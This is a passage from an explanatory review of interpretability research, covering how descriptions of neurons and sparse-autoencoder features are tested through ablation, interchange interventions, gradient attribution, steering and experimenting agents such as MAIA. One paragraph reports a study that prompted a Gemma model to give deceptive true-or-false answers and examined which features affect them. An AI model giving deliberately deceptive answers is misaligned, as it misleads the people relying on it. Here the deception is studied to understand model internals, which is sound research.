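When the researchers trained classifiers on small sets of top-ranked neurons, the Gaussian ranking gave the best accuracy and Probeless was usually the least accurate of the three. They then shifted the chosen neurons from their typical values for one tense towards their typical values for another, and checked the word the model predicted. An edit worked if it changed the tense but kept the same verb, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept". The table shows results for layer 2, at the point where shifting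 more neurons stopped helping.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% of words, 60 neurons | 26%, 150 neurons | 38%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 28%, 110 neurons | 19%, 100 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 29%, 50 neurons | 25%, 80 neurons | 37%, 50 neurons |

The ranking that was best for reading an attribute was generally the worst for changing it. Antverg and Belinkov still found some overlap between the information neurons encode and the information the model uses. However, their edits were large. They moved the top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between its two averages, which may have taken it well outside its natural range. The results therefore show which neurons *can* change the output, but are weaker evidence about which ones normally do.

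Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for SAE features. They told a Gemma model to give deceptive answers to true-or-false questions, and used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts truth from the model's activations. They ranked features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

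Ablating 16 features from both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

Part of this gap comes from the design, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on both lists partly for their estimated effect on the answer. When they picked features using half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller. Features on both lists flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent, and random features again flipped 1 per cent. So a feature that indicates whether a statement is true is more likely than a random one to affect the answer, though it may be a worse choice than features selected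 for their effect.

### Used for something else

A model may use the information in a unit for a purpose other than the one the unit's description suggests. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops and might make a capital letter more likely or help to count sentences.

Ablating the neuron could show whether it helps the model capitalise words or count sentences. If the model stops capitalising the word after a full stop but can still count the sentences in a passage, the neuron probably helps with capitals. The opposite result would suggest that it helps with counting. The neuron could also do both, or affect something that neither task measures.

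A neuron's position in the network can matter too. Huang and colleagues point out that two neurons might both have the description "numerical values" even though one, in the first layer, detects a number and the other, in a middle layer, compares two numbers. They therefore tested each concept on two tasks.

A unit may also have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a feature can make a coherent contribution without always promoting the same words. The full-stop neuron, for example, might promote a capital letter in a novel and a digit after "3." in a table of measurements. Researchers would need to intervene in many contexts and compare the effects, because a result from one context might not hold in others.

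Neurons can serve several purposes at once. In Antverg and Belinkov's test on Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons made the model predict the right word with the wrong gender in 37 per cent of cases. It caused other mistakes in another 12 per cent, so the edit had affected more than gender.

### Redundant units

Even if the model uses a unit to handle years, ablating that unit may have no effect. Suppose units A and B both fire on years, and a later layer needs only one of them to be active. Ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other is still active, so an experiment has to ablate both to show that the model uses them.

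Antverg and Belinkov could typically set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's output. Other neurons may have carried the same information, so this doesn't show that the model ignores the ones set to zero.

Ablation can make neurons look unimportant when they do affect the output, as the Spanish gender test shows. Setting 50 neurons to zero produced errors only 1 per cent of the time and never produced the intended change, whereas shifting 50 neurons from the same ranking changed the gender of 37 per cent of words. This may be because setting neurons to zero only removes evidence that other neurons still supply, while shifting them adds strong evidence for the other gender.

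### Interchange interventions

A better test would predict exactly how the answer should change. Huang and colleagues use an interchange intervention, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on another input. To test whether a unit carries the year in a simple calculation:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the unit's activation. This is the source input.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", the base input, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded value. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
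3. Read the next word.

If the model answers 2001, the unit carried the year and the later layers used it. If it still answers 2024, the swap wasn't enough to change the answer. Any other answer means the unit affects the output, but not in the way the description suggests.

This test has two advantages over ablation. It sets the unit to a value that the unit takes on real text, and random damage is unlikely to produce the answer 2001. When Antverg and Belinkov set 80 to 90 per cent of a layer's neurons to zero, the model made many errors, but most were nonsensical punctuation.

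The model must be able to do the task without any intervention, since otherwise a wrong answer could come from the model's own weakness. Huang and colleagues then repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs on which the altered run gives the source input's answer) / (all pairs tested)

If the output matches the source's answer for 64 of 256 pairs, the IIA is 25 per cent. Researchers can also swap a group of units together and calculate the IIA for the group.

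### GPT-4's descriptions under intervention

Huang and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose six concepts that covered about 80,000 descriptions, or 27 per cent of the total, and wrote two tasks for each concept.

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Choose the right tense; tell whether a verb takes an object |
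| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the office a person held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the right tense; give the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Match a verb to its noun; match a pronoun to its noun |

For each task, they collected at least 30 words or phrases that fitted the concept, checked that GPT-2 XL answered correctly with all of them, and formed 256 random base-source pairs. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations at the word in question, such as "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is". In later layers, they swapped activations at the last word of the prompt, because the model has usually moved the relevant information there by then.

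They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to swap. The first took the neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions most confidently named the concept. The second took neurons whose measured activations were high on words that fitted the concept and low on the other words in the test. The third took neurons at random. They swapped between 1 and 100 per cent of the neurons, so each method had to find useful groups of neurons, not just one.

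On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did about as well as randomly chosen ones. They did better only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than neurons chosen by measured activation. Huang and colleagues conclude that using GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would work about as well as choosing at random.

A neuron's inputs still seem to reveal something about its causal role. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose measured activation best matched the concept accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. The problem was GPT-4's account of when the neurons fire, which Huang and colleagues had already found to be often wrong in a separate check. A more accurate description should have picked out more of the right neurons.

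The comparison favours the neurons chosen by measured activation, because the researchers measured activation on the test inputs themselves. Those neurons were certain to be active on the test words, while a neuron that GPT-4 labelled "locations" might never have fired on "Canada".

The test also requires more of a neuron than many descriptions imply. Huang and colleagues drew both words in each pair from the same concept, pairing one number with another or one country with another. If a neuron fires equally strongly on every number, swapping its value between two numbers changes nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to recognise numbers. Swapping in its value from a word like "college" would test that role. The researchers' definition of the test allows such words, but these pairs did not include them.

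### Work spread over many units

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. One objection is that this standard is too strict. For example, 100 neurons might each carry a small part of the evidence for the year, with the answer changing only when more than half of them indicate a different year. Swapping any one neuron would then give an IIA of zero, while swapping all of them would give 100 per cent. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore miss their contributions.

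The objection to testing single neurons is fair, and Huang and colleagues accept that neurons may be the wrong unit for studying causal effects. Even the smallest groups that had an effect in their tests contained hundreds of neurons. In the middle and later layers, they saw effects only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers at once.

But the objection doesn't explain the poor result for GPT-4's descriptions, because the comparison with random neurons already used groups. If the descriptions had correctly identified hundreds of neurons that jointly represent locations, swapping that group should have changed more answers than swapping a random group of the same size, but on most tasks it didn't.

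A correct description of a neuron may not help someone control the model's output. If a neuron holds a hundredth of the evidence for the year, "years" may be a good label for it, but editing that neuron alone won't change the year the model gives. A more sensitive measure, such as the change in the probability of "2001", could detect a small contribution even when the answer stays the same.

Researchers who swap directions instead of single neurons face the opposite risk, that a direction can pass the test without having the role they think it has. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. In rough outline, neuron A is 4 for the year 2023 and 0 for 2000, but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron B is always 0 on ordinary text, but the answer would change if it became negative. The example then combines them in a direction that gives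 A and B equal weight.

| | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, 2023, before the swap | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Base, 2023, after the swap | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Giving the direction its value from the source lowers the sum from 4 to 0 by lowering both neurons by 2. This makes B negative, which changes the answer to 2001. The direction passes the test only because the swap activates a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. Swapping A alone would have left the answer at 2024. The same could happen with an SAE feature, since its direction usually combines many neurons.

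### How often a strong association has a matching effect

SAE features are supposed to have clearer meanings than neurons, so they might be expected to do better. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) estimates how often a strong association for an SAE feature comes with a matching effect. The study trained SAEs on two layers each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature fired. If a token makes up one in 10,000 of all next tokens but one in 100 of those after the feature fires, it is over-represented by a factor of 100.

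The researchers took the 150 features with the strongest associations in each layer and tested them on separate text. They subtracted each feature's contribution and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the associated token, compared with other tokens:

S = (increase in error on the associated token − increase in error elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

A feature passed if S was above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and removing the feature worsened predictions of its associated token. For each feature, the researchers also tested three control features on that same token. The controls came from the same layer and had similar firing rates and activation strengths, but different associated tokens.

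Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable control. The pass rate was 45% for the features and 0.5% for the controls, and the rate for features ranged from 24% to 58% across layers. The control rate is so low partly because of how the study combined the three controls. With only one control per feature, it is 2%. The researchers revised the analysis after seeing the results of an earlier run, but that run gave a similar result, with pass rates of 46% for the features and 7% for the controls.

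Some of the features that failed may still have had effects that the test missed. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers built directions that should strongly affect a chosen token and ablated them. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions but only 40 per cent of the SAE features passed, so a weak test is unlikely to explain most of the failures. In the larger model, ablating the directions often had the wrong effect, so the check gave little information about the test's sensitivity.

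The pass rate was higher, at 0.65, when features were added where they are normally inactive instead of being removed. In at least one of the two tests, 0.70 of the features had an effect that matched their association. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports no matched controls for the addition test, so these higher figures are harder to interpret.

These rates may be optimistic for ordinary descriptions. The concept associated with each feature was the next token, which is close to the model's output. Descriptions such as "years" or "legal documents" refer to the input and don't specify the feature's effect on the output. The study also covers only small models, and only the features with the strongest associations.

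### What activation data can't identify

More data or a better statistic wouldn't necessarily fix this. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, you can't determine the effect of an intervention from activations and outputs on natural text. Their pair of units that always have equal values shows why. Each of these formulas gives the same output on every natural input:

| Output formula | Effect of raising only the first unit by 1 |
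|---|---|
| second unit | 0 |
| first unit | +1 |
| average of the two | +0.5 |
| 5 × first unit − 4 × second unit | +5 |
| 4 × second unit − 3 × first unit | −3 |

We can't tell from the data which formula is right, because no natural input changes one unit without the other, and collecting more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. An intervention does change one without the other, and its effect could have any size and either sign.

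The proof assumes very little about how the network responds to unusual activations, and a real network's responses may be less extreme than the worst cases the proof allows. The proof covers numerical scores that researchers use to select features, such as correlations, but the same problem applies to descriptions written from exemplars, which contain even less information about the output.

Fortunately, researchers with access to a model's weights don't have to guess. They can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the planned change in activation and average the result over prompts:

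attribution = average of (change in activation × rate of change of the output)

If the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, and ablation would lower the activation by 3, the predicted effect on the output is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. The full formula adds up these products over all the activations that the intervention changes. One backward pass through the model, the computation used in training, gives the rates for a prompt.

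One study compared attribution with the usual scores on SAEs from GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, in 11 tasks such as naming a country's language. In one example, a Gemma model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

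The broader comparisons gave similar results. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, fitted to the association between the feature's activation and the output, was right in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for features that fired earlier, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. A probe that read every position would probably have done better.

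Guo and colleagues also checked which method picked the feature with the largest effect under steering. Across the four models, attribution ranked that feature first in 16 of 28 comparisons, the statistical method in 3, and the size of the probe's coefficient in 1.

Attribution is an estimate, and it is most reliable for small changes. When the researchers steered features at five times their maximum activation, the predicted effect was off by more than half for most features. Attribution would therefore be unreliable for predicting the effects of steering as strongly as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A real intervention at the intended strength is still the better test.

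An accurate description is a good reason to test a unit. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to narrow their search for text units before measuring which ones to delete. In the null-controls study, features with a strong association had about a 44% chance of passing the ablation test, compared with about 2% for a single matched control. A researcher who assumed that every strongly associated feature had the matching effect would still have been wrong more often than right by that test.

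## Describing a unit by its effect on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an SAE feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. An explainer shown those sentences would probably write "business competition", which would be accurate. But when the feature is active, the model becomes more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war". Someone who forced the feature to a high activation to get text about rival companies would probably get text about battles instead.

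"War" is an output-side description of this feature. A unit's output is simpler than its inputs in one respect. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. A neuron may fire for complicated reasons, but as Shone and Dunlap explain, it always adds the same vector (a list of numbers) multiplied by its activation. An SAE feature also has a fixed vector, the direction d in the SAE formula. If you can work out how that vector changes the next word, you can describe the unit's output without collecting exemplars.

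### VocabProj and TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first, VocabProj, borrows the model's own last step. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies the final residual stream by a large matrix that holds one list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. VocabProj applies the same step directly to the unit's vector, v:

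w = W × LayerNorm(v)

where W is the matrix, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, and w is the resulting list of token scores. Suppose that v is (2, −1, 0.5), and leave out the rescaling. With invented weights for three tokens, the scores are:

| Token | Weights | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | (1, −1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 | 3 |
| "table" | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
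| "peace" | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 − 1 + 0 | −3 |

This unit promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". If it raised the final score of "war" by 3 and left the score of "table" unchanged, "war" would become about 20 times as likely relative to "table". Gur-Arieh and colleagues have GPT-4o mini write the description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and records the score of every possible next token at each position. It then repeats the run with the feature forced to a high activation. The explainer receives the tokens whose scores changed most on average.

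Only TokenChange is an intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj "correlative", but it calculates the unit's direct contribution to the output from the weights rather than measuring correlations in text. It ignores anything that later layers do with that contribution, which is reasonable near the end of the model but risky near the start, where many layers follow. VocabProj's descriptions of outputs were worse in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

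Both methods can describe a unit only through tokens. A feature that tracks position in a sentence might have a consistent effect on the output that no list of tokens could describe.

Output-based descriptions also take little computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing the features in Gemma 2 2B's feed-forward layers from exemplars takes about 140 times as much computation as using VocabProj and nearly 400 times as much as using TokenChange. That estimate assumes a fairly small sample of 25,000 passages, and a larger sample would widen the gap.

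### A steering test

To compare these methods with the usual one, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. A description passed if the feature's average peak activation was higher for the first five.

The output test uses steering:

1. Force the feature to a chosen activation while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. Repeat this at four strengths, for 12 short texts in all.
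2. Do the same with two other features picked at random.
3. Show a judge, GPT-4o mini, the description and the three sets of texts, and ask which set matches.

A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time. The same activation might barely change the model's output for one feature and turn it into nonsense for another, so the researchers chose activations that shifted the model's next-token probabilities by fixed amounts. They measured the shift with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the ablation score does.

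The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test for three of the study's groups of units. The margins of error are one to three percentage points.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma SAE features, input | Gemma, output | Llama SAE features, input | Llama SAE, output | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
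| Exemplars, best of many drafts (Choi and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds, one description | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

For the Gemma features, descriptions from exemplars scored higher on inputs, while descriptions from either output-side method scored higher on outputs. Combining all the evidence improved both scores, raising the input score ten points above that of exemplars alone. Knowing which words a feature promotes can therefore help an explainer work out what activates it.

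For the Llama neurons, descriptions written from exemplars matched the steered text barely more often than guessing would. Choi and colleagues' descriptions, selected for how well they predict activation, had the highest input score in the table but scored only about two points higher on outputs than ordinary descriptions from exemplars. Optimising a description to predict when a neuron fires therefore did little to make it a better description of the neuron's effect on the output.

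In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output evaluation, descriptions from exemplars matched TokenChange on the Llama SAE features and beat VocabProj by almost eight points. These figures don't quite support their claim that output-side methods do better on this evaluation across all the models and types of feature. Perhaps the Llama features tend to promote words related to the ones they fire on, so that both kinds of evidence lead to much the same description.

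The input scores are hard to compare across columns. If an SAE feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, the result is a tie and the description fails. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a wrong description should pass about half the time. The 85.6 per cent for neurons is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the low scores for Llama's SAE features are less serious.

The output test also has weaknesses. The judge only has to tell one feature's texts from those of two random features, so a broad description like "conflict" would probably pass about as often as a specific one like "trade war". Two of the four steering strengths were also negative. Many SAE features, including those tested here, can't fall below zero when the model runs normally, so half of their steered texts were produced with feature values that never occur in normal use. A negative value should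 suppress a concept that a positive value promotes, but the researchers did not separate the two effects.

To check the judge, the researchers had three graduate students pick the matching set for 100 features, and a statistical test supported using GPT-4o mini in the students' place. Six students also rated descriptions of another 100 features directly. Exemplars again did better on inputs and VocabProj on outputs, though VocabProj's advantage was smaller than the researchers expected. They suggest that people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many short texts.

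### When the two descriptions differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the descriptions from exemplars and from VocabProj for 100 Gemma features to see how often an output-side description would add something new.

| Relation | Share | Description from exemplars | Description from VocabProj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Storytelling genres, particularly horror, drama and fantasy | Dramatic, horror and suspenseful stories |
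| Different aspects that fit together | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Output broader or more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and the study of birds |
| No clear relation | 13% | Notable locations, organisations or events | Self-reflection and purpose |

The comparison included only descriptions that had passed their tests, so the unrelated pairs are less likely to be mistakes. For the same reason, the shares may not hold for features in general. The boundary between the groups is a matter of judgement, since a reader could reasonably call the two bird descriptions similar.

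Output-side descriptions can also help with features that have no exemplars. Neuronpedia listed some Gemma features as "dead" because they had never fired on its sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 of them from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange identified. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the features fired on at least one prompt, but only 9 per cent did in the feed-forward layers.

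About three quarters of the successes needed only a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. So these features can fire, but a lone token at the start of a text is unusual, and the result doesn't show that they do anything on ordinary prose. With up to 1,600 prompts per feature, some might also have fired on tokens chosen at random.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues score output-side descriptions without a multiple-choice question. They let the model continue a prompt normally and then with an intervention on the feature. Another language model reads each continuation and estimates how probable the description is. The score is

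score = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

If the description has a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.008 after the steered text, it has become eight times as likely, and the score for that prompt is log 8, or about 2.1. A description unrelated to the feature's effect should score around zero.

A strong enough intervention will make a model produce the same words whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore say that scores should only be compared between interventions of the same strength, which they measure with KL divergence.

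Paulo and colleagues tried the method on SAE features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. SAE features scored higher than random ones, and the explainer's descriptions scored higher than random descriptions. Many features with poor input-side scores had effects that were easy to describe. One of them makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although they found no simple description of its inputs. Its detection score was 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

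The feature fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next. An explainer would have to predict likely next words itself to recognise that pattern in the inputs. It's much easier to notice that the steered text keeps mentioning reputation.

Paulo and colleagues expect this advantage to grow as models improve, because the computation leading up to a feature may become harder to describe while some features' effects on the output stay simple.

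### Choosing features to steer

If input-side and output-side scores usually went together, the distinction would matter less in practice. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that high values of both are rare in the same feature. They took 100 SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and projected each onto the vocabulary, as VocabProj does, to get its 20 most promoted tokens. They then gave each feature two scores:

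- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that also appear in its list of 20.
- The output score measures whether steering with the feature makes a token from its list likely. They steered very strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the token from the list that then ranked highest. The score is roughly the rise in that token's probability, with a penalty if it still ranks low.

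In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both.

A feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has forms of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strength changed a continuation of "She saw a" from a woman in the distance to a teacher, and at high strength the model mostly repeated "school". Arad and colleagues say the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Too high a strength also made the model repeat one word.

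The "primary" feature affected the output, but VocabProj would have described that effect wrongly, because the feature's direct projection gives "primary" and the later layers turn the signal into "school". TokenChange would probably have found "school", because it measures the scores after those layers have run. A feature with a clear effect may therefore get a low output score because its projected list is wrong.

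The input score is similarly narrow because it requires a feature to fire on the same tokens it promotes. The feature that fires on business competition and promotes "war" would probably score near zero, even though its inputs are easy to describe. The study shows that features which promote the tokens they fire on are mostly in early layers and usually steer poorly, but features in late layers may still have inputs that can be described.

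Even when a feature scores well on both, its top token can be a misleading guide to what steering produces. Steering with a feature whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over. Steering with another, whose top token is "long", produced "term". In both cases, the model seemed to supply the word that often follows the top token.

The output score was useful for choosing features. On AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered text for the intended concept, fluency and following instructions, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement after they discarded features with low output scores. That compares their results with the figures that AxBench's developers had published for SAEs. Arad and colleagues' own scores without filtering were already higher, so a fairer comparison is within their study:

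| Features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published by AxBench | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Prompting the model instead, published by AxBench | 1.08 | 1.07 |

By this comparison, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. That is still a substantial gain for a test that needs only one model run per feature. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked about twice as well as the best SAE features.

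### What neurons add

Shone and Dunlap read neurons by their output in the same way in part 1 of their work for Anthropic (November 2026), using a more elaborate version of VocabProj called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the lens to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

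A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it shows how much a slight change to each number in an earlier layer changes each number late in the computation. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text, so unlike VocabProj, it partly accounts for what later layers do. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that very noisy values from some positions corrupt this average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

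The "John" neuron from the first section shows why the output is worth reading. Its description in Choi and colleagues' database leaves out the name. The neuron's output contains the name, but an explainer working from the passages would have to infer that a password cracker and the writer of the fourth Gospel share it, even though it may not appear in either passage.

However, this neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and this neuron's gate opens only when the product is negative. Multiplying the neuron's vector by a negative number reverses it, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list, including "John", which a researcher who read only the top would have missed.

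A neuron can respond to many different situations, but it can add only one vector or the reverse of that vector. That vector could still promote unrelated words such as "John" and "carburettor" together, but Shone and Dunlap estimate that this happens in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Their estimate depends on the J-lens giving an accurate reading of each vector, though they also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

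They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly, which fits Huang and colleagues' failure to change an answer by swapping a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Reading outputs can therefore suggest what a neuron contributes even when its contribution is too small to change the answer.

In part 2, Shone and Dunlap used neurons' vectors for steering, which worked about as well as methods that need training. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the model adds the vector only in contexts that activate the neuron, whereas a researcher who steers with the same vector adds it regardless of context.

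### Forced effects and normal ones

Steering shows that a unit can push the output in some direction, but not whether it normally does, which depends on when the unit fires, how strongly, and what else is active at the time. In the null-controls study, for example, adding features where they were normally inactive had the expected effect more often than removing them did.

High steering strengths widen the gap between the steered output and how the model would plausibly behave. To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues were more careful. When they doubled their two target strengths on 800 Gemma features, the results were similar but the text was more degenerate. They kept the lower values because the stronger ones no longer reflected plausible model behavior.

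Very weak activations wouldn't make a good test. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a Qwen model have most of their influence at the extremes of their natural range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. An activation from those extremes would be a sensible strength for steering, because the neuron actually reaches such values and the model is likely to depend on it when it does.

According to its combined description, the "war" feature also helps the model write "war" when the subject is business. Neither of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests checks this. Their input test can show that the feature fires on business competition, and their output test can show that forcing it on produces text about war. To test whether the feature helps the model write "war" in a business context, you could give the model a sentence such as "The two supermarkets have started a price", ablate the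 feature, and see whether "war" becomes less likely. If it does, the feature normally contributes to the phrase. If it doesn't, other units may be supplying the same word, or the feature may affect the output only when someone forces it on.

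## Agents that test descriptions by experiment

Most explainers read a fixed set of exemplars chosen for them, write a description and stop, even when one more example would show that the description is wrong. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act on the results, can look for that example itself. It proposes a description, writes inputs that should and shouldn't make the unit fire, measures the activations and revises the description.

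Take EleutherAI's feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and suppose that all of its exemplars happen to contain "don't stop". An agent might go through three rounds of tests (the activations are invented):

| Description being tested | Text | Activation on the last word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | "Please don't stop" | 8 | fits |
| | "Please stop" | 0 | contradicts |
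| | "the bus stop" | 0 | contradicts |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | "Please don't go" | 0 | fits |
| | "We won't stop" | 7 | contradicts |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | "We never stop" | 0 | fits |
| | "the bus won't stop" | 7 | fits |

"Please stop" and "Please don't stop" differ by one word, so that word must cause the difference in activation. The most useful tests are those for which the candidate descriptions make different predictions. More passages containing "don't stop" would not help to choose among the three descriptions, because they would fit all of them.

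The agent also has to try inputs that shouldn't activate the unit. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, an agent wrote sentences about music videos to check a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". The feature turned out to be about recorded evidence, and videos in general didn't activate it.

### MAIA

MAIA, the agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs this kind of test on vision units. A user asks what a neuron responds to, and GPT-4V answers by writing short programs that call a set of tools. Atkinson and Feucht list five:

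- retrieve the neuron's exemplars from a dataset
- generate a picture from a text prompt
- edit an existing picture according to an instruction
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe some pictures
- record an experiment, so that its results stay available in later rounds

If a neuron fires on pictures of birds on branches, exemplars alone can't show whether it responds to the bird or the branch. MAIA can test this by using its editing tool to remove the branch from a picture. The comparison is less clean than one between two sentences, because an image editor may also change the lighting or the background.

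The earlier comparisons can't show how much the experiments help. The researchers who roughly tied with MAIA had the same tools. MILAN runs no experiments, but it is also an older and weaker captioning system. In *Beyond Top Activations*, MAIA did no better than simpler methods.

Atkinson and Feucht describe another experiment, which tested whether MAIA's findings were useful. In a network trained to recognise dog breeds, MAIA picked out neurons that responded to one breed whatever the surroundings. A simple classifier that used only those neurons did better on test pictures than one that used all the neurons.

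Later systems kept the basic design. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can use newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reuse earlier experimental results in its code. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA to label visual concepts, but instructs it to try only one to three prompts or edits at a time. After 25 rounds, the software prompts MAIA to conclude.

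### FIND

To find out how well agents experiment, researchers need units whose behaviour they already know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 artificial functions for this purpose. Some compute formulas, some transform strings of letters, some look up facts such as a country's capital, and some imitate neurons by rating how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. The agent can run a function on any input but can't see its code.

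In one published run, the hidden concept was "road transport". GPT-4 first tried six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. In the next batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost zero, so GPT-4 tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. After a last round with motorcycles, helicopters and submarines, GPT-4 answered "ground transportation vehicles".

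That is close, but it would lead a reader to expect the function to respond to trains, and GPT-4's earlier results had shown that it barely did. In another run, GPT-4 misread its results more seriously. It wrote that the output of a numerical function fell steeply between −6 and 0, although the values available to it showed the fall between 5 and 8.

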